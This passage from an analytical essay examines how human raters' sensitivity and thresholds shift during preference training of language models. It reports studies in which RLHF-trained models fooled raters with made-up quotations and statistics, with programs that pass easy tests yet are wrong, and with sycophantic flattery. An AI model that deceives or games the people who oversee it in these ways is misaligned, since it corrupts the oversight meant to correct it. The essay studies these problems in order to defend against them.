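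Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own inputs. The team had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped those who did badly in practice, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining raters were therefore probably more careful than typical ones.

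Nobody judged the same question twice, and the raters didn't know whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one. They gave their confidence that it was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as disapproval. They reported these results for 250 questions per task:

| | Reading, QuALITY reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
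|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. Wen and colleagues report that the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 percentage points with the Arena reward.

The false-approval rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, which makes them more informative than an ordinary before-and-after comparison. In the worked example, F rose partly because training removed the obvious flaws and left the subtle ones. That can't explain a rise on a fixed set of questions where both answers are wrong. The trained model's wrong answers were more convincing than the starting model's to the same questions. But training failed to correct the answers to these questions, so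 the rates may not apply to all flawed outputs.

### How the wrong answers got through

The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' outputs. They used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions from either model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones (71% with the QuALITY reward, 76% with the Arena reward and 90% in programming). The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

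The raters' comments suggest that after training, the reading model argued more consistently and its invented evidence was more plausible. Before training, its inventions were often irrelevant, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained model stuck to its answer and backed it with made-up quotations or statistics. Raters would therefore have found fewer contradictions to help them catch wrong answers.

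The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to catch. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the rater's, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the rater still caught it. The trained model also split its code into fewer functions and used more complicated control flow, which made its programs harder to check by reading. It made fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

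None of this requires the model to intend to deceive. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and the raters checked programs with a handful of easy tests. A model that got good at passing the reward's tests would also do well on the raters' tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models using the answer key as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only a little or fell, and the false-approval rate rose much less than in the main experiment. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make wrong answers so much more convincing. However, the comparison is partly unfair on reading questions because the reward didn't depend on the arguments. These stayed unconvincing, and raters often answered "unsure", which counted as disapproval and kept the false-approval rate down.

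The confidence ratings could give several points on the ROC curve, but the payment scheme distorted them. In programming, raters earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $4 at 75%, $1 and $2 respectively for a wrong one, and $2 for answering "unsure". A rater who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues designed the scheme this way to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as probabilities. Even so, after the model was trained, raters more often approved wrong reading answers with full confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in approvals at 75% confidence.

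### The results as sensitivity and criterion

Wen and colleagues conclude that training weakened people's ability to evaluate outputs. A higher error rate could also come from a more lenient threshold, so it helps to convert the results to d′ and c. Let A be the approval rate, E the error rate and π the share of outputs that are sound. Approvals are hits plus false approvals, and errors are misses plus false approvals:

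A = πH + (1 − π)F

E = π(1 − H) + (1 − π)F

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes F, and adding them removes H, which leaves

H = ½ + (A − E)/(2π) and F = (A + E − π)/(2(1 − π)).

These rates cover all outputs, including those where only one of the models was wrong. The calculation below uses the published error rates and changes in approval. It sets the share of correct answers at 52% before training and 50% after for the Arena reward, and keeps it constant at 52% for the QuALITY reward and 35% for programming. It sets the starting approval rate at 55% for reading and 42% for programming; the 42% figure makes the starting F match the published 29.6%.

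| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, QuALITY reward | 62% → 52% | 48% → 70% | 0.35 → −0.47 | −0.12 → −0.30 |
| Reading, Arena reward | 64% → 66% | 46% → 63% | 0.46 → 0.09 | −0.12 → −0.37 |
| Programming | 66% → 65% | 30% → 52% | 0.94 → 0.35 | 0.07 → −0.22 |

For the reading tasks, d′ barely depends on the assumed starting approval rate. With the Arena reward, d′ falls from about 0.46 to about 0.09 for any starting rate from 50% to 60%. In programming, starting rates between 35% and 50% give an initial d′ between 0.84 and 1.10, but the drop stays between 0.57 and 0.61. If one person judged each output, every d′ in the table has a standard error of at least 0.16, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

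Sensitivity fell in all three settings, and the criterion c moved towards leniency. In the programming setting, approval and error both rose by about 14 points, so A − E stayed the same. If correctness also stayed the same, the hit rate H did too, and all the extra approvals went to wrong programs.

With the QuALITY reward, people ended up approving wrong answers more often than right ones, so d′ is negative. Their error rate was 58.5% on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. Counting "unsure" as disapproval can't explain this by itself, because someone who approved outputs regardless of whether they were correct would still be wrong only about half the time here.

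As in the worked example, c can fall while the raters' threshold stays the same. The same people judged both models' outputs without knowing which was which, so a general loss of strictness would have raised approval of both. If the threshold didn't move, z(H) shows how far the average sound output lies above it, and z(F) shows the same for the average flawed output. With the Arena reward, flawed outputs moved up by 0.43 units of noise and sound ones by 0.07. In programming, flawed outputs moved up by 0.58 and sound ones didn't move. With the QuALITY reward, flawed outputs moved up by 0.59 and sound ones moved down by 0.24. These data can't rule out that raters judge a polished argument by a different standard from a clumsy one.

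Flawed outputs gained more in every case, as they do in the theoretical model when their apparent quality varies more. But Wen and colleagues compared only the start and end of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether sensitivity falls steadily with optimization pressure or drops suddenly.

### Training without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the original code. They reproduced the training result with the Arena reward, in which the reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the original starting model answered B in 88.5% of cases.

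The reason is in the code. Both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. They could therefore judge whether an argument sounded good but had almost no way to tell whether it was true.

The policy also received little of the story. The code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than an eighth of what Llama 2 could handle. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that the shortened one lacked enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can do little better than guess, and it can raise its reward only by making the guess sound good.

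The reward model's lack of access to the passage explains the flat accuracy better than any weakness in the raters does. In the theoretical model, optimization raises soundness as long as the reward model scores sound outputs higher on average than flawed ones. Before training, people who had the passage could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with a d′ of 0.35 to 0.46. The reward model could not check answers against the passage, so its scores contained very little of this information.

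Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena reward, giving the full story to both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To isolate the effect of the story, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again removed most of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story was essential to the improvement. Accuracy didn't fall in this run either, so the slight decline in the original must have involved the older model, the lack of reasoning, or random variation. Wen and colleagues were mainly concerned that approval would rise without any gain in correctness, which could still happen if a policy stays near chance while its reward climbs.

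The programming experiment had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the trained model's programs were so hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so they don't know how much of the effect these faults produced. The reward also included two easy tests, but the team chose them openly to imitate its raters, so they are not the same kind of fault.

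Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design. They argued that raters with little time can't check every answer against a long article, and that a reward model without the article imitates that situation. They also pointed out that the judges in earlier experiments with QuALITY had not seen the whole story. They defended the truncation as common in popular training software, and said many companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier experiments had other help in assessing an argument, and that the original paper never mentions the missing story or the truncation.

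The reply is partly right, since raters in real projects often approve answers they haven't checked. But the raters in this experiment had the passage and three minutes to read it, which gave them some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The reward model simulated a rater with no passage. Limited computing power is a valid reason to shorten long texts, but here the shortening made most questions unanswerable, and a developer who noticed that could switch to shorter passages.

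The original paper presented its training as standard practice, in contrast to experiments that deliberately induce misleading behaviour. That claim doesn't hold for the reading task, but Chandna and colleagues found no fault in the measurements of the raters, so those results still hold. People with a passage, a time limit and a financial incentive to be right were much worse at judging arguments from a policy that had learned to make them persuasive but had no way to make them true.

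Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the wrong answers were in the corrected run. If people approved 63% of them, as in the original experiment, approved wrong answers would make up 18% of all outputs at 72% accuracy, compared with about 22% before training and 31% after it in the original. Raters could therefore lose nearly all their sensitivity and still approve fewer wrong answers than before training, if training made wrong answers rare enough.

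### Advisers who try to persuade

Several experiments have deliberately optimized for persuasion. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used QuALITY. Its judges could not read the story but saw arguments from language models that could. Either two models argued for opposite answers, or a single adviser model argued for one answer, which was right half the time. The researchers made the models more persuasive with a form of best-of-n selection, generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model found most convincing.

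Judges became more accurate as the two debaters became more persuasive, presumably because persuasive skill helps the debater arguing for the correct answer more than it helps the opponent. Judges did not become more accurate when a single adviser became more persuasive. Preference training resembles the single-adviser setup more closely when a rater approves or rejects one output, and it resembles a debate only when a rater compares two outputs that happen to disagree.

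In an earlier experiment with human advisers, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing one adviser. If we treat the single adviser's case as one output to approve or reject, with an unbiased threshold, 74% implies a d′ of 1.29. If we treat the debate as a choice between two outputs, 84% implies a d′ of 1.41. Signal detection theory would predict most of the ten-point difference from hearing both sides, even if the judges were no better at assessing each argument.

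*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on a much larger scale. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain reported their views before and after talking with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Some of the models had received extra training to be persuasive. In one method, a reward model picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies at each turn. The extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%.

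The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive models filled their replies with facts and figures, and more of these were wrong. This is direct evidence that selecting for one human response, in this case being persuaded, can lower factual accuracy even when nobody rewards the models for errors.

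The persuasion experiment is weaker evidence about sensitivity. Participants reported how much they agreed with a political position, and a person can be persuaded by a conversation while doubting much of what the model said. Participants did not judge individual claims, so the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) cannot be calculated. Most preference training also has a broader goal than changing someone's mind about a policy, and the pressure to persuade competes with other qualities that raters like.

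### What users rewarded at OpenAI

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for approval can create an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems through user feedback, which they distinguish from paid annotators' judgments. The best-documented case is the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI began to withdraw three days after its release.

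OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback in particular can favour agreeable answers.

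Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that the model has learned to be liked for the wrong reasons. Users' ratings had shaped the update, so a positive response from more users was unsurprising. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as it should, and at least some of them could still see a difference.

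It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether users failed to recognize flattery or recognized it and liked it. If they failed to recognize it, flawed outputs had become hard to tell from sound ones, which lowers d′. If they recognized it, they gave a thumbs up to answers they knew to be uncritical, and their ratings weren't an attempt to judge soundness. Unlike paid raters, users have no instructions to follow. The episode shows that training on user approval can make a widely used model flatter people, but it provides little evidence about how a trained annotator's sensitivity changes.

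### Closer pairs in later rounds

Companies that collect preference data in rounds have raters judge better and better models, so their records might show whether raters' sensitivity falls, though most of the published records are old. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their models roughly every week and sent the new ones to crowdworkers, partly because their reward models became less reliable among high-scoring outputs. They attributed this to a shortage of training data of that quality. The finding doesn't show that raters became less sensitive, because a reward model trained on few good outputs can have trouble ranking them even if people don't.

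For the 2023 report on Meta's Llama 2 models, raters chose the better of two answers and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). The share of labels in the "negligibly better" category grew over Meta's 14 rounds. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on 81% of the pairs marked significantly better but on only 55% of those marked negligibly better, so the average label became less informative for the reward model as that category grew.

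As a model improves, its worst answers disappear, and two answers to the same prompt are more likely to be about equally good. Even a rater with perfect sensitivity would then rate more pairs as only slightly different, so the trend toward smaller reported differences doesn't show that raters had become less able to judge.

Signal detection theory, at least in its simplest form, makes the alternative explanation look even weaker. Suppose a rater reports a negligible difference whenever their impressions of two answers lie within half a unit of each other, and the noise in each impression has a standard deviation of 1. If the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1.5, the rater reports a negligible difference for 16% of pairs. If training narrows that spread to 0.5, the figure rises to 25% with no change in the rater. If the spread stays at 1.5 but the rater's noise doubles,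 the figure falls from 16% to 11%, because noisier impressions tend to be further apart.

A rater who has become less sensitive in this way would thus report fewer close calls. Real raters may notice their own uncertainty and choose "unsure" more often, which would widen the band and raise the share of close calls again. The share would also rise if flaws became harder to see, because sound and flawed answers would then make similar impressions. A rise in the share alone therefore can't show whether flaws became harder to see or the answers really became closer in quality.

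## What moves a rater's threshold

In the worked example of training against a fixed rater, the measured c fell even though the rater's threshold never moved. With real raters, the threshold itself can also move. As a model improves, flawed outputs become rarer, which gives raters a reason to approve on weaker evidence. Raters also get used to better outputs, which may make them stricter.

### The best threshold

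A rater who knows how common flawed outputs are, and how much harm each kind of mistake does, can calculate where the threshold should be. Let x be the rater's impression, measured from the midpoint between the two classes. Under the standard model, a sound output is exp(d′x) times as likely as a flawed one to make that impression. Multiplying this ratio by the overall odds of soundness gives the odds that this particular output is sound. The rater should approve when those odds exceed the cost of approving a flawed output divided by the cost of rejecting a sound one. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best threshold:

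c = [ ln(P(flawed)/P(sound)) + ln(cost of approving a flawed output / cost of rejecting a sound one) ] / d′

For a rater with a d′ of 1.5 and equal costs, the formula gives these results:

| Share of outputs that are flawed | Best c | Flawed outputs approved | Sound outputs rejected | Flawed share of approved outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 20% | −0.92 | 57% | 5% | 13% |
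| 5% | −1.96 | 89% | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| 1% | −3.06 | 99% | under 0.01% | 1.0% |

When 5% of outputs are flawed, the rater should approve about 89% of the flawed ones. In 1,000 outputs, this rater catches about 6 of the 50 flawed ones and rejects 3 sound ones. A rater who approved everything unread would make 50 mistakes, only two or three more than one who read carefully. A rater who kept the threshold at the midpoint would catch 39 flawed outputs but also reject 215 sound ones.

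This leniency is an error only if the two kinds of mistake have been weighted wrongly. If approving a flawed output does 19 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the best c at a 5% flaw rate returns to zero. If it does five times as much harm, the rater should approve 56% of flawed outputs and reject 5% of sound ones. A developer who scores raters on plain accuracy has given the two mistakes equal weight, perhaps without meaning to.

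The threshold that makes a rater right most often is a poor one for training a reward model. It treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is hard to justify in preference training. Rejecting a sound output loses one example, but approving a flawed one can reward a flaw that the optimizer then amplifies. Extreme leniency also makes labels less informative. With the threshold at the midpoint, the rater approves sound outputs 55 percentage points more often than flawed ones. At a c of −1.96 the difference is only 11 points, and estimating it with the same relative precision takes about seven times as many judgments of each kind of output.

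### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied rare flaws mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. The target corresponds to the flaw, and answering "absent" corresponds to approval. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and tumours in mammograms.

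Both d′ and c can be calculated from the averages in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). When targets fell from 50% to 10% of displays, misses rose from 42% to 60%, and false alarms on empty displays fell from 2% to 0.4%. On the scale used for raters, d′ hardly changed (2.26 to 2.40), while c moved from −0.93 to −1.45. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the formula gives an optimal shift of more than 0.9, so people moved their threshold a little over half that far.

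Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When prevalence fell, the criterion shifted towards "absent" by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. These standard deviations reflect variation between participants, so the figure isn't directly comparable with c. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Larger drops in prevalence produced larger criterion shifts, and they found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

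The average of 1.80 is probably too high, although the direction of the shift is well established. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often happens when weak results go unpublished, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

### The part played by feedback

Raters seldom learn whether each label was right, which affects how far the laboratory results apply to them. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted almost one standard deviation more when people received feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that "absent" was correct, so people learn to expect that answer.

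Without feedback, the threshold can move the other way. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people sorted items that varied along a continuous scale. As examples of one category became rarer, they widened the category to include milder cases. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. In search tasks, however, removing feedback has usually weakened or eliminated the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

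For a rater, looking for one wrong figure in a long answer resembles visual search, while deciding whether an answer is condescending resembles sorting items along a scale. As a model improves, the same rater could therefore become more lenient about factual errors and stricter about tone.

These results also count against the theory that raters estimate how common flaws are from how often they reject outputs. Suppose that a fifth of outputs are flawed, and a rater with a d′ of 1.5 starts at the best threshold for when misses and false alarms are equally bad. This rater rejects 12% of outputs. If the rater takes that 12% as the true share of flaws and adjusts the threshold to match, the rejection rate falls to 7%, then to 4%, and keeps falling. On this theory, the low-prevalence effect should be strongest when people have only their own answers to go by, but experiments have found that it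 is weaker then.

### Whether the threshold really moves

A rising miss rate can have causes other than a moved threshold. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and eye-tracking studies show that they often don't look directly at the rare targets they miss. They may also press the "absent" key out of habit before they have finished deciding, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) describes. A rater who skims the second half of a long answer, or clicks "approve" out of habit, could produce the same pattern.

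In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) proposed mind wandering as another cause. They had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, without feedback. The target appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. Once the researchers took these answers into account, knowing the prevalence did little to improve most of their predictions of who would miss a target.

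The title overstates the evidence. For displays that contained a target, the best-fitting model had no link from prevalence to misses or to mind wandering, so that model can't explain why people miss rare targets more often. Other parts of the analysis found both links, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably acts partly through mind wandering and partly directly. Mind wandering also led people to report more targets that weren't there. An increase in both misses and false alarms suggests lower sensitivity, whereas the combined evidence from 29 publications suggests that sensitivity stays stable and the criterion moves.

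Changing the apparent consequences of people's answers also reduces the effect, which is easier to explain if they are adjusting a threshold. The experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reduced it with rewards. In other work, researchers told people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses, and people then found more of the rare targets. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people overcorrect and report too many tumours. Rewards and feedback could also make people pay closer attention, so these results support the threshold account but don't prove it.

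### When the AI is usually right

No published experiment appears to have varied the share of flawed outputs shown to preference raters while tracking both d′ and c. The nearest studies gave people AI help and measured their effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them recommendations from an algorithm. According to Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations uncritically and didn't improve with practice. Those with a weaker algorithm, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and became better at working with it.

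Less effort doesn't always mean more agreement. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people put in less effort when the AI system made a confident prediction, but still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgment.

Lack of time can have a similar effect to lack of effort. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

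Lower effort and rare flaws reinforce each other in pushing a rater's best threshold toward approval. The best c is the log-odds of a flaw divided by d′, so a less sensitive rater should rely more on the odds. When 5% of outputs are flawed and both kinds of error are equally bad, halving a rater's d′ from 1.5 to 0.75 through inattention moves the best c from −1.96 to −3.93, where the rater approves practically everything.

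### The price of vigilance

Raters who are paid for accuracy have less reason to make an effort as flaws become rarer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable. A rational manager may then delay adopting the better system, use it without supervision, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

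Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, derive the result in a more general form. In their model, an AI system's answer is wrong with probability p. A worker who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability q(e), so the final answer is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the worker is paid R for each right answer, more effort raises expected pay at the rate R · p · q′(e), and the worker stops adding effort where this rate equals the marginal cost of effort. The incentive weakens as p falls, because effort raises pay only when there is an error to catch.

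In a simple case, q(e) = e and the cost of effort is e²/2, so the worker chooses e = Rp. To have the worker catch half the errors, the employer must set R at 0.5/p. The expected pay per task is then 0.75 if the AI system is wrong half the time, 9.75 if it is wrong 5% of the time, and almost 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The effort costs the worker only 0.125 in every case.

More elaborate pay schemes have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy. Yin and colleagues prove that the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort still grows without limit as p approaches zero. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, it grows at least in proportion to log(1/p). Their proof covers random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other workers.

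Their solution is to plant errors in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. In the simple case, the worker's effort equals the share of planted tasks multiplied by the bonus, and does not depend on p. With errors planted in 5% of tasks, a bonus of 10 leads the worker to catch half of all errors, for an expected payment of only 0.25 per task.

Planting errors also makes flaws more common. If 5% of ordinary outputs are flawed, planting flaws in another 5% of tasks raises the share of flawed outputs the rater sees to almost 10%. With a d′ of 1.5, and if approving a flawed output is as bad as rejecting a good one, the best threshold c moves from −1.96 to −1.48. A rater using the best threshold would then approve 77% of flawed outputs instead of 89%.

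The scheme works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from real ones. The theory also assumes that workers care only about pay and effort, so it may overstate how much it costs to keep them vigilant. Intrinsic motivation reduces the low-prevalence effect, which suggests that some people have reasons other than money to keep searching.

### Rising standards on Arena

The pressures described so far mostly make raters more lenient, but the best field evidence shows people becoming stricter. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined how often Arena's users voted "both bad" on pairs of models that had not changed. They used 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs from May 2023 to August 2024. Each model was either a dated version that its company promises not to alter or a model with published, fixed parameters.

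For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The overall share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3% about five months later.

The earlier simple model of "both bad" votes gives an idea of how far the threshold might have moved. If the two impressions are independent and similarly distributed, each answer fell short about 39% of the time at first and 48% later, which corresponds to a threshold rise of about 0.23 standard deviations of the impressions.

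Chen and colleagues tested several explanations that don't involve stricter voters:

| Possible explanation | Test | Rise in "both bad" votes, points per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder or different prompts | Control for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Harder or different prompts | Only easy English prompts in one-turn conversations | 1.30 |
| Companies quietly changed how they ran the models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
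| Companies quietly changed how they ran the models | Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Compare votes only between one page change and the next | 1.03 |
| Different people voting | Compare each voter with themselves | 1.90 |

The comparison within voters covers 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month. When the same identifier voted on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rejection rate rose by 2.30 points a month. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. For each month later that people joined, they were 1.25 points more likely to reject a given pair on their first recorded vote.

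The log contains no prompts or answers, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical text. For prompts flagged as recurring often, the estimate was 1.61 points, but too imprecise to rule out no change. Each identifier also represents a network address, which several people may share. The rise appears in so many other tests that stricter judging is the most plausible explanation, though the size of the rise is less certain. Among the few pairs with votes spread over at least six months, for instance, it was 1.10 points a month.

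The researchers explain the rise with adaptation-level theory, in which people judge each new thing against a reference level set by everything similar they have experienced. As better models appeared, that level would have risen even for people judging old ones. The average Arena model of August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet the share of "both bad" verdicts across all votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, suggesting that raters' expectations rose about as fast as the models improved.

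This adaptation appears to be slow. Arena chose which models each voter saw, so Chen and colleagues could test whether voters became harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. When the better model in the previous comparison was 100 rating points stronger, the chance of a "both bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. When each voter was compared only with themselves, the chance fell by 0.25 percentage points, a slight move towards leniency.

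The drift was also similar across models, so the researchers could correct for it. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change in "both bad" votes from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Anyone who collects approval labels over a long period could use frozen outputs in the same way, but the correction would also remove any justified rise in what users need.

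### Comparisons that stay put

Raters' absolute verdicts became harsher, but their choices between answers barely changed. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes on frozen pairs, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a margin of error of 1.9 points in either direction over the full 7.4 months. The share of "both bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. The 2023 result is less clear because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models.

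Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, also found stable comparisons on Arena. Lee measured each pair's preference margin, the distance of the win rate from 50%. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, margins from the first 50 votes were largely similar to those from the last 50, with no drift towards zero. Early and final margins had a rank correlation of 0.93, but a rank correlation would stay high even if every margin shrank by the same proportion, so the direct comparison of early and late votes is better evidence. Lee discarded ties, and the result doesn't show whether people found either answer acceptable.

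Raters' absolute standards can therefore shift while their relative judgments stay the same, as signal detection theory predicts. A higher threshold turns some decisive votes into rejections of both answers, which could change each model's share of the remaining decisive votes. But in the simple model with normally distributed impressions, raising "both bad" votes from 15.5% to 23.3% increases the stronger model's share by less than one percentage point.

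If closer scrutiny had made voters better at telling the two models apart, the stronger model should have won more often. But the comparisons were stable, and their margin of error leaves room for a gain in sensitivity of no more than about 12% during 2024. A higher threshold alone is the simpler explanation, though the votes can't rule out closer scrutiny that revealed more flaws in both answers and lowered voters' opinion of both equally.

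### The screen in front of the rater

A change in the rating interface can move raters' thresholds even when the outputs and the raters' experience stay the same. In Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, AI recommendations lowered people's thresholds but barely changed their accuracy.

People who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, while those who explored the evidence without one took 48.5 seconds. Between the training round and the test, thresholds fell significantly for people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, but not for those who explored the evidence or worked alone. Sensitivity improved in every group, and most among those who explored the evidence. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation acts as an anchor that people gradually adjust to, and that it discourages the effort needed to improve their own judgment.

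For a rater with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral threshold, the largest shift in the experiment, 0.34, would raise the approval rate from 23% to 34% for flawed outputs and from 77% to 86% for sound ones. This assumes that the recommendation pushes the rater towards approval. A tool that highlights possible errors might make the rater stricter instead, and some AI overseers became stricter when they read long accounts of another system's checks.

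Not every change to a rater's screen matters. Chen and colleagues estimated the jump in "both bad" votes at each of eleven major changes to Arena's voting page. The jumps, whether up or down, averaged 1.6 points in size, the same as at dates when nothing had changed. Those updates changed the page's layout and software, whereas the recommendations in the word-theme experiment gave people an answer before they had formed their own. Many labelling tools now show a model's suggested label first, so a company that adopts one partway through a project could suddenly shift its raters' thresholds.

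### Which way a long programme drifts

No study has followed the same preference raters through a long training programme, so any forecast has to combine separate findings. The low-prevalence effect depends on raters experiencing flaws as rare, and they may not if their standards rise as models improve. On Arena, people rejected both answers about as often at the end as at the start, even though the models had become much better. Where quality is a matter of degree, as with helpfulness or style, raters who keep meeting better models are therefore likely to become stricter. Hiring new raters wouldn't reset the standard if they have also been using better models elsewhere.

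A wrong date or a bug in a program is an error regardless of what the rater is used to. As training makes such errors rare, raters should grow more lenient about the ones that remain. This effect is strongest if raters learn after each item that approval was correct, or if their pay depends on overall accuracy. Missing errors also makes raters more lenient, because their thresholds depend on how common flaws seem.

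The balance should also change over time. While models are improving quickly, raters' expectations keep rising, and strictness about quality should have the larger effect on approval rates. If improvement slows, standards may level off, but factual errors remain rare and reviewing remains tedious. Late in a programme, raters could be rejecting more answers for being bland while approving most of those with factual errors, and these changes could offset each other, leaving the overall approval rate almost flat.

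Choosing between two answers avoids much of this drift, since neither side of the screen is the safe default and the rater doesn't have to remember a standard. But it doesn't solve the problem of effort. When the two answers are nearly always equally good, careful reading rarely changes which one the rater should pick, so a rater paid for accuracy has as little reason to read closely as one who approves single outputs.

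## Measuring drift in raters

Calculating d′ and c separately for each kind of flaw would show shifts that an overall approval rate hides. But it wouldn't show what caused them, because either number can change when only the outputs change.

### What a falling c can't show

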